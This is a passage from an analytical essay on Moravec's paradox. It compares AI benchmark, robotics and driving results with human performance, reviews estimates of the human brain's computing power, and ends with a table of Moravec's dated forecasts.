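The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The next models after the launch did no better than the first: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects one of them. In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

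With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after machines could finish the games. The remaining human advantage was cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

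The early scores do not support the paradox, nor do the later ones refute it. The designers looked for tasks that people can do and machines cannot, so finding some is no evidence that such tasks are common. This is Narayanan's complaint about selected examples. The speed of the change is more informative, because "easy for people, hard for AI" was a correct description of these games in March 2026 and a wrong one by September. Anyone using it to predict which skills would stay out of reach would have done badly.

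These results do little to weaken Moravec's own claim, because the games leave out what he thought was hard. The foundation made them turn-based so that quick reactions would not matter, and it wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception. An early experiment supports the idea that perception was not the main obstacle. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, so the model could evidently read the screen. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

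Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, cites the paradox to explain why chatbots from late 2025 did badly at *Zork*, a 1977 text adventure in which the player explores an underground world by typing commands. They completed less than 10% of the game on average, and the best model got about 75 of 350 points. Giving them the manual made no difference. ChatGPT kept returning to a mailbox it had already emptied, which few people would do. But *Zork* is a hard game and Gerrits tested no human players, so the result shows a weakness in those models without establishing that people would do better.

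### Adding numbers and counting zeros

Economists who want to measure how hard people try often pay them to do something dull, such as counting the zeros in a table. These "real-effort tasks" are a useful test of the paradox because nobody designed them with AI in mind. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them to 23 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model tried 20 versions of every task, working from a picture of what a human participant would see on a screen. Only exactly correct answers counted.

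| Task | What the model had to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Number pairs | Find the two numbers in a 4 × 4 grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Letter decoding | Turn seven digits into letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Sequences | Give the next number in a pattern | 90.0% |
| Distorted text | Copy 12 warped letters and digits | 77.4% |
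| String entry | Copy nine symbols, such as slashes and brackets, with their spaces | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros | Count the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones | 27.2% |
| Sudoku | Complete a 6 × 6 grid | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues see a pattern much like Moravec's. The models found tasks that economists consider demanding, such as addition, the easiest, and tasks that require looking carefully hard. They averaged 47% on the three tasks that are mostly looking and 81% on the other five. The researchers advise economists who want to be sure their volunteers are human to prefer counting and copying tasks.

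The exception is Sudoku, a pure reasoning puzzle, which had the lowest score of all. Some of the failures may be due to the experiment's limit on answer length. A model could produce at most 2,048 tokens per answer, including its private reasoning, and any answer that ran over counted as wrong. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word.) Working through a Sudoku, or listing 150 cells one at a time, can easily exceed that limit.

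Averages over 23 models also understate what the better models could do. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time and copied the symbols correctly 75% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. Picking the best model for each task would have given 93.1% overall. There was no human group, so we don't know whether people would do better than 85% at counting zeros. People miscount them too, and economists use the task because it is tedious. The results are decent evidence that the visual tasks were harder for most models in early 2026. They are weak evidence that the tasks were hard for machines in general, since a very simple program can count zeros once the table is text instead of a picture.

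### Recognising images and speech

Programs matched human test scores in image recognition in 2015, eleven years before they did in research mathematics. The image test, ImageNet, gives a program five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the main object in a photograph belongs to. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reports that a person who practised the categories and then labelled 1,500 pictures got 5.1% wrong. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 4.94% for a neural network.

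The human score was low partly because the test's categories include about 120 breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart. A small child would do worse than the program at naming breeds, but would know how far away a dog was and whether it was coming closer, which the test didn't measure. The test also used photographs from the internet, which tend to show things from the usual angles. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu and colleagues (2019) had people photograph household objects at odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its back. Leading programs were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs. Later models, trained on far more pictures, made up much of that loss.

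Speech recognition followed a similar course. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong et al., 2016) reported that Microsoft's system got 5.9% of words wrong on a standard set of telephone calls, the same as professional transcribers. The next year, Saon and colleagues at IBM had transcribers work more carefully and measured their error rate at 5.1%, so parity came slightly later than Microsoft had claimed. The calls were between two strangers on a set topic, with each voice on its own channel. The test left out noisy rooms, people talking over each other, and many accents. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that five commercial systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones.

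These dates count against the paradox if "hard for machines" means that machines take a task over late. Machines matched people at naming objects and transcribing calls about a decade before they could do research-level mathematics. Moravec could answer that each test covered only a small part of perception, and the failures on objects seen from odd angles support him. But the same answer applies to mathematics, since FrontierMath covers only a small part of what mathematicians do.

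### Robots in unfamiliar homes, and driverless cars

Robots do well in homes they have never seen when the job is small. Etukuru and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Utility Models*, trained a wheeled robot with one arm to do five things: open cabinet doors, open drawers, pick up napkins, pick up paper bags and set fallen objects upright. It succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. That figure includes retries, which a separate AI model triggered when it judged that an attempt had failed.

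Robots do worse at longer or more varied jobs. In *OK-Robot*, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a robot fetch objects that people named and drop them somewhere else, in ten real homes. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, and 82% in uncluttered rooms. A person would do nearly all of these jobs without thinking, though neither team measured human performance.

In *π0.5*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. That data combined about 400 hours of mobile robots working in about 100 homes with data from other robots and the web. The robots put dishes in the sink and made beds, often with mistakes, and the company gave credit for each step they completed. They did better in unfamiliar homes as the number of training homes grew. With data from 104 places, they did about as well as robots trained in the test homes.

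Larchenko and colleagues (2025) entered the same model in an independently run contest, as described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*. They adapted it to 50 household chores in a detailed simulation and came first with a score of only 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. People steering the same simulated robot by remote control had recorded 200 successful examples of each chore, so the robot's body was capable of the work but its control was inadequate. Robots may have improved a good deal since 2025, given how quickly the scores for games and mathematics rose. But in 2025, when machines could already win medals at mathematics contests for schoolchildren, tidying a kitchen was still a research problem, as one would expect from the paradox.

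Results from driving count against the paradox. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo employees wrote the study, but the crash reports behind it are public because American regulators require them. The 56.7 million driverless miles were too few to compare deaths, since American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles.

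Waymo's cars work under easier conditions than human drivers do. They keep to areas the company has mapped in detail, carry laser sensors, and can ask remote staff for advice. They have still mishandled rare situations, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Even so, the cars see and move through traffic among unpredictable people, and they appear to have a better safety record than human drivers. That fits badly with the idea that all sensorimotor skills will be among the last that machines master.

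Driving a taxi is probably easier for a machine than working in a kitchen because it doesn't depend on touch. A car has to steer, brake and accelerate without hitting anything, while a kitchen robot constantly has to handle objects that slip, bend and break. If so, "perception and movement" is too broad a category, and the part that remains hard is skill with the hands.

### Comparing the computation of robot and language models

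Test scores don't measure how much computation a skill needs. If perceiving and moving take about a million times more computation than reasoning, as Moravec's 1991 estimates implied, models that control robots should by now be much larger than models that do mathematics.

Robot models have far fewer parameters, the values a neural network learns in training, than large language models. The predecessor of the kitchen-tidying model, described in *π0* (Black and colleagues, 2024), has 3.3 billion parameters and runs on a single gaming graphics card. The language model described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has 671 billion, about 200 times as many. Most companies keep the sizes of their latest language models secret, but those models are unlikely to be smaller.

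The comparison changes when it is made in operations per second. A neural network does about two FLOP per token for every parameter it applies, and DeepSeek-V3 applies only 37 billion of its parameters to any one token. At 50 tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed, it does about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The robot model also processes tokens, but most of them are pieces of pictures. It takes pictures from up to three cameras, divides each into 256 pieces, and repeats this about twice a second, so it has to process about 1,600 tokens a second.

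| | π0 (robot control) | DeepSeek-V3 (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3.3 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters applied to each token | About 3 billion | 37 billion |
| Tokens per second | About 1,600, mostly read | About 50, written |
| FLOP/s | About 10^13 | About 4 × 10^12 |

These figures are rough, and a different writing speed or number of cameras would change them by a factor of a few. But they still show that the robot model does about as much computation per second as the language model, despite having far fewer parameters. If a hard mathematics problem takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, solving it takes about 7 × 10^15 FLOP, the same as controlling a robot for roughly twelve minutes. Neither comparison suggests a millionfold gap.

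The algebra program EQP ran on a very weak computer, but it could do nothing except algebra. The machines that can reason about almost any subject turned out to need hundreds of billions of parameters and chips that cost as much as a car, which counts against the claim that reasoning needs little computation. Moravec might answer that most of those parameters hold language and common sense, which he never thought needed little computation, and that formal reasoning is still a thin layer on top. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because nobody knows how to separate that layer from the rest of the model.

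A small model can do some reasoning, too. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Nvidia's winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition had 4 billion parameters, about the same as the robot model. To score 24%, it needed special training on artificial puzzles and further training on the test puzzles as it solved them. A model's size is therefore a poor measure of the least computation a skill requires, and mostly reflects what engineers found worth building.

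Engineers have good reasons to keep robot models small. A larger model is only useful with enough data to train it, and no collection of recorded movements is comparable in size to the text and pictures on the internet. The first language and vision models that researchers attached to robots had learned from text and pictures that contained no robot actions. Robots also need to respond quickly, since one that takes ten seconds to react can't catch a falling cup. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of data, slow responses and heavy computation among the main obstacles in the field.

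The other defense of Moravec is that the robot models lack the skill in question. A model that scores 26% on household chores shows only how much computation is enough for that score. Matching a person might take a thousand times more, and the figures above don't rule that out. Physical Intelligence's robots improved when they trained in more homes, which suggests that data limits them more than computation does for now. A proper test would train robot models of several sizes on the same large set of recordings. If performance kept improving with size well beyond the size at which language models can reason well, Moravec would be right about the computation.

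Driverless cars come closest to such a test at a human standard, because braking decisions cannot depend on a reply from a data centre. The driving software therefore has to run on a computer that a car can carry, power and cool. Such a computer is powerful by the standards of 1991, but its limits make it hard to maintain that seeing and moving must take vastly more computation than reasoning does.

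## Estimates of how much the human brain computes

Without an estimate of how much the brain computes, nobody can say whether a kitchen robot lacks computing power or only good software. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, found published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. They differ mostly because the researchers were estimating different things.

Moravec got his figure from robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was so slow at simple stereo vision that he became convinced machines were much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. McCarthy, by contrast, joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins rather than faster computers.

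### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is part of the brain, and it suited Moravec because programmers had already written software that did something like its job. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the picture. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect either, and the retina seemed to process about ten pictures a second:

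1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

| Step | Moravec's value | Assumption | Other possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections per picture | 1 million | Each fibre of the optic nerve signals one edge or movement and nothing else | More, if the fibres carry other information |
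| Instructions per detection | 100 | A short program does everything the retina does at that point | A few hundred in Moravec's article of 2000; far more in some recent models |
| Pictures per second | 10 | Nothing faster matters to the eye | Up to 50 |
| Size of brain ÷ size of retina | 100,000 | The rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina | 1,000 to 1 million |

The estimate is a product of four numbers, so a tenfold error in any of them changes it tenfold. If a detection took 1,000 instructions, for example, the retina would be equivalent to 10,000 MIPS and the brain to 10^15 instructions a second. If it took 10, the brain's figure would be 10^13. Errors can also cancel. If each of the four numbers is either ten times too high or ten times too low, six of the 16 combinations leave the estimate unchanged, eight make it wrong by a factor of 100, and two by a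 factor of 10,000.

The number of pictures per second is the least uncertain of the four. People can't tell pictures apart above about ten a second, but they can see a light flicker at up to 50 flashes a second, so the error is at most fivefold.

The instruction count is less certain, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that it also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to the brightness of the surroundings. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict when ganglion cells fire, and Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions a second per cell. Scaling up from the networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But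 they predict the exact pattern of electrical pulses, which may be more than seeing requires, and nobody has shown that they need to be so large.

The ratio of brain size to retina size is the weakest step in Moravec's estimate. He took the retina to be less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large. The ratio also depends on whether one compares volume, neurons or synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to 1 million times as many synapses.

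Sandberg preferred to count neurons, because the retina and the brain are built too differently to compare by volume. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them exaggerates the retina's share of the brain. He also suspected that evolution had optimized the retina more than most of the brain, in which case his figure would be too high. On the other hand, neurons in the cortex have more connections and more feedback between them, which might make his figure too low, but none of these arguments includes an estimate of the size of the effect.

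Moravec's estimate may have risen by a factor of ten, to 10^14 calculations a second. *Mind Children* (1988) is usually credited with 10 trillion, or 10^13, although Carlsmith's review of the literature gives 10^14 for that book as well. Moravec's figure for the retina was 10^9 in both decades. If 10^13 is right for the book, he changed only the ratio of brain size to retina size, from 10,000 to 100,000.

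Moravec thought chess supported the later figure. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov using the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that figure, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too, so this check rules out very little. It also depends on Deep Blue's program being a fair measure of how much computation good chess takes, and later programs have played better on much weaker computers.

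Moravec also checked his estimate using memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate. Computers had kept roughly that ratio since the 1940s because customers bought more speed or more memory, depending on which they were short of. AI chips have since departed from it. Nvidia's V100, which Carlsmith uses for comparison, does 10^14 FLOP/s with 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory, or one byte for about every 3,000 operations a second. Since the ratio came from what computer buyers chose, there is no reason to expect brains to follow it.

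Carlsmith tried the same approach with a larger part of the brain. A neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, so recognising ten pictures a second, as people can, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that sorting pictures uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity and that fully matching human performance would take a hundred times as much computation as the network uses. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He says he more or less made up the 1% and the factor of a hundred, and other choices give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

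### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method needs no theory of what any part of the brain is for. A neuron signals by firing, which sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses with other neurons. The method counts these signals:

operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per second at each × operations per spike

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of computing, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he assumed that a synapse needs five milliseconds to reset and got about 10^16. The Foresight Institute reached its estimate of 10^16 by the same kind of multiplication.

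These figures are for a brain whose synapses are all working as fast as they can. In a real brain, most synapses are idle most of the time, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. At one spike a second, the 100 trillion connections in Kurzweil's estimate would carry 10^14 signals a second, 1/200 of his 1999 figure.

Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One FLOP is enough to add the spike's effect to the receiving neuron, and the rest is a margin for learning and other complications. He also allows each of the 100 billion neurons 100 to 1 million FLOP/s to compute whether it fires, which gives the same range. Because he started from one simple model and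 added similar margins to both estimates, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The true figure could be far higher if single neurons do more than the simple model allows. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A brain with 100 billion such neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

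Carlsmith gives this result little weight. A smaller network might do as well, and the researchers were trying to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely. The difficulty of predicting something is also a poor measure of what it can compute. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't be used to do a supercomputer's calculations.

Counting parts can also give a figure that is much too high. A V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked and assumed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate its speed at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Neuroscientists may be making a similar mistake if the brain uses large groups of unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity.

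### Doing the brain's work and copying the brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked how much computation it would take to run a copy of a human brain. An emulation reproduces the brain's inner workings, in the expectation that the right behaviour will follow. Nobody knows how much detail that takes, so they made a separate estimate for each level. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three levels that the participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

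- A spiking neural network, which tracks when each neuron fires and how strongly it affects the others, needs 10^18 FLOP/s.
- An electrophysiological model, which also tracks electrical currents within each neuron, needs 10^22.
- A model of the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of chemicals in the cells, needs 10^25.

Their full list runs from 10^15, for a model that lumps neurons into groups, to 10^43, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. According to Carlsmith, the figure for the spiking network may be too low even by their own method. They assumed 10^15 components, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which gives 10^19.

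An emulation of a spiking network has the same synapses that Carlsmith counts, but it updates all of them every millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives. With 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^18 updates a second. If the program does some of its work only when a spike arrives, and each synapse receives one spike a second, it does that work 10^15 times a second.

An exact copy of the brain could do everything the brain does, but doing the same tasks may take far less computation. A computer can add one line of a supermarket receipt in about three instructions, while emulating a cashier who does the sum mentally would take at least 10^18 FLOP per second of mental arithmetic. Simulating a computer's hardware can also take far more computation than reproducing what it does. Programmers once simulated the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. A computer running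 at about a billion cycles per second ran the simulated chip at about a thousand cycles per second, so each simulated cycle took roughly a million cycles on the computer. A program that reproduces only the chip's instructions needs far fewer.

Moravec estimated that doing the brain's work would take 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions a second), or 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His 10^14 and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 can therefore both be right.

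More computing power alone wouldn't be enough to emulate a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But according to Carlsmith, by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle is that researchers don't know enough about what each neuron does.

### A limit from energy

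The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many bits of information it can erase each second. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing 20 watts by that amount gives a maximum of about 7 × 10^21 bits erased a second.

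Converting bits to FLOP requires another assumption, about how many bits each FLOP erases. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers has 16 bits of input and 8 bits of output, so it erases at least 8 bits. At that minimum, a computer with the brain's energy supply could do no more than about 10^21 FLOP per second. Current digital multipliers erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which lowers the limit to 10^19.

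However, the brain doesn't compute in FLOP, and a computation can in theory avoid erasing anything by keeping its inputs. The limit therefore holds only if a computer can replace each bit the brain erases with about one FLOP or less. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that it can. The best argument for this is that a single spike in the cortex uses at least 10 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so the brain has much less room for hidden computation than the limit alone would allow.

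The limit makes it unlikely that doing the brain's work requires 10^25 FLOP/s. It doesn't contradict the estimate that emulating the brain's chemistry would take that much, because simulating a chemical reaction can take many more operations than the number of bits the reaction erases.

### Communication and memory

Computers are often limited by how fast they can move data rather than by arithmetic, so processors sit idle until data arrives. The problem gets worse as machines grow, because the number of connections has to rise faster than the number of processors. The brain also uses a good deal of its energy for communication, at least 10% by one rough estimate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, therefore compares brains with computers by how fast they move information.

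TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how many links a computer can follow each second in a huge random network of points. In a brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links, and a spike follows a link when it reaches a synapse. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second per neuron, the brain scores between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In November 2014 the highest-scoring supercomputer, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

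This method doesn't require deciding what counts as an operation. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, and researchers can estimate how many there are. But the method leaves out communication inside neurons, and a point in the test's network has only about 32 links, while a neuron has several thousand. AI Impacts argued that the number of links followed matters much more than how they are arranged.

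Converting the result to FLOP/s is harder to justify. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, they would do about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports another comparison, in which Christiano estimated that a V100 chip moves data about ten times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones. If the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as the chip, it does no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

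Estimating from memory gives the opposite result. At one byte per synapse, it takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to hold as much as a brain, and together they do at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The brain evidently has different proportions from a computer, with a great deal of memory and slow communication, so an estimate of its arithmetic depends on which of these is measured.

A FLOP/s figure is also not enough to determine whether a particular computer could do a brain's work. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program recomputed them at every step. Carlsmith replies to this objection that he assumes enough memory and communication to keep the processors busy. That is reasonable, because a machine still has to do the arithmetic once it has the data. But Izhikevich's workaround shows that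 extra arithmetic can sometimes replace missing memory, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the rest of the machine.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He sorted the estimates into four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part whose function computers can reproduce, calculating an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and inferring computation from communication within the brain. He trusted the first most. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

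Estimates based on the brain suggest how much computation is enough, but a machine might need less. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when there is only one other bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. There is already evidence that some of the brain's work takes less computation. By the calculation in the previous section, DeepSeek-V3 writes at reading speed with about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the bottom of the range Carlsmith found plausible. But people do much more than write, so this doesn't show that 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s is enough for everything the brain does.

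His figures cover only running a finished system. Training takes far more computation. One image classifier he mentions uses 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. He is a philosopher by training, and he says neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also suspects the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

### Whether anyone can count a brain's operations

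Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any estimate in FLOP/s depends on how brain activity is converted into FLOPs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One could count a FLOP every time a neuron could fire. If neurons can fire up to 1,000 times a second, 100 billion of them give 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting a FLOP every time one of their 10^15 connections could carry a signal gives 10^18. Counting the FLOPs needed to model the cells accurately, including the currents in them, gives Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^22. These estimates differ by a factor of 100 million for the same brain, and nothing in the brain itself shows which is right.

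The usual reply is to count the computer's operations instead, by asking how many FLOP/s a machine needs to do a given set of tasks as well as a person, however the brain itself works. Moravec and Carlsmith were both asking roughly this. The reply works, but the answer depends on the tasks and the software, and it may fall whenever somebody writes a better program. The brain therefore has no single FLOP/s figure. Anyone who claims that a machine has reached single-brain parity needs to state the assumed value for the brain as well as the price of the machine.

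### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOP/s, reports that estimates in the literature range from 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question has "no canonical answer". It uses the brain only as a reference unit and doesn't claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind. It also puts the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes, partly on the basis that a synapse has 4.7 distinguishable states. The study it cites found 4.7 bits, or about 26 states, but correcting this doesn't change the memory estimate's order of magnitude.

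Two other recent estimates build on Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses it directly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it to about 3 × 10^16, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient, and allows for a hundredfold error either way. Neither estimate adds new evidence about the brain, so their rough agreement with Carlsmith shouldn't make anyone more confident in his figure.

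*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Another calculation in the paper gives 6.2 × 10^18. The lower range corresponds to 86 billion neurons, each firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, with 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing. Like Kurzweil's estimate, it assumes everything in the brain is running at full speed. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 firings a second, the same multiplication gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

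Estimates of the computation needed to emulate a brain are even less certain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom that range from 10^15 to 10^30, excluding the most extreme levels of detail. Its own method multiplies the operations needed for each neuron and synapse by the estimated number of each. More complex models of neurons or synapses would raise the total in proportion.

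| Method | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up the retina (Moravec) | 10^14 instructions/s | Instructions an efficient program needs to do the brain's work |
| Scaling up neural-network models of the retina (Carlsmith) | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s | Operations needed to predict when the cells fire |
| Scaling up image recognition (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | Operations needed to match human vision, extended to the whole brain |
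| Synapses at full speed (Kurzweil) | About 10^16 calculations/s | Signals the synapses could carry |
| Synapses at average speed (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | Signals the synapses do carry, at 1 to 100 FLOP each |
| Neurons at full speed (*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*) | 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s | Operations if every neuron fired as fast as it could |
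| Emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s | Operations needed to copy spikes, currents or chemistry |
| Energy limit (Carlsmith) | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s | The most operations 20 watts could pay for, depending on bits erased per FLOP |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | Spikes reaching synapses |
| Communication converted to arithmetic (AI Impacts) | About 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | Operations of a supercomputer that communicates as fast as the brain |
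| Overall judgement (Carlsmith) | 10^15 FLOP/s probably enough; more than 10^21 unlikely to be needed | Operations sufficient for any cognitive task a person can do |
| Reference value (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*) | 10^16 FLOP/s | One brain-equivalent, by convention |

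## Moravec's dates for a machine with the power of one brain, and what happened

Moravec predicted many times when a machine would match the power of one human brain, and he kept changing both his estimate of the brain's power and the price of the machine. In the early 1970s he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and imagined a government project costing billions of dollars. By the late 1990s he had raised the estimate to 10^14 and was writing about computers that cost $1,000.

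The table lists Moravec's dated forecasts, counting one instruction as one operation. In a 2004 note, Moravec recalled his forecasts from 1974, the late 1970s and 1988. The essay *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) contains four more. The 1995 forecasts come from an interview in *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995). Where Moravec gave a number of years rather than a date, the table adds that number to the year of writing.

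| Made in | Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Power of a brain, given an effort like the Apollo programme | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | Power of a brain | 10^12 | "Great cost" | About 1988 |
| 1978 | Power of a brain | 10^12 | $10 million | About 2000 |
| 1978 | Power of a brain, partly in special circuits | 10^12 | A year's salary | About 2000 |
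| 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | – | – | 2010 |
| Late 1970s | Power of a brain, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | 10^12 | That of a supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | Power of a brain | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1995 | Universal robots; conscious machines; human-level robots | – | – | 2010; 2030; 2040 |
| 1998 | Power of a brain | 10^14 | Tens of millions of dollars | About 2008 |
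| 1998 | Power of a brain | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 1999 | Robots with the mind of a lizard | 5 × 10^9 | – | 2010 |
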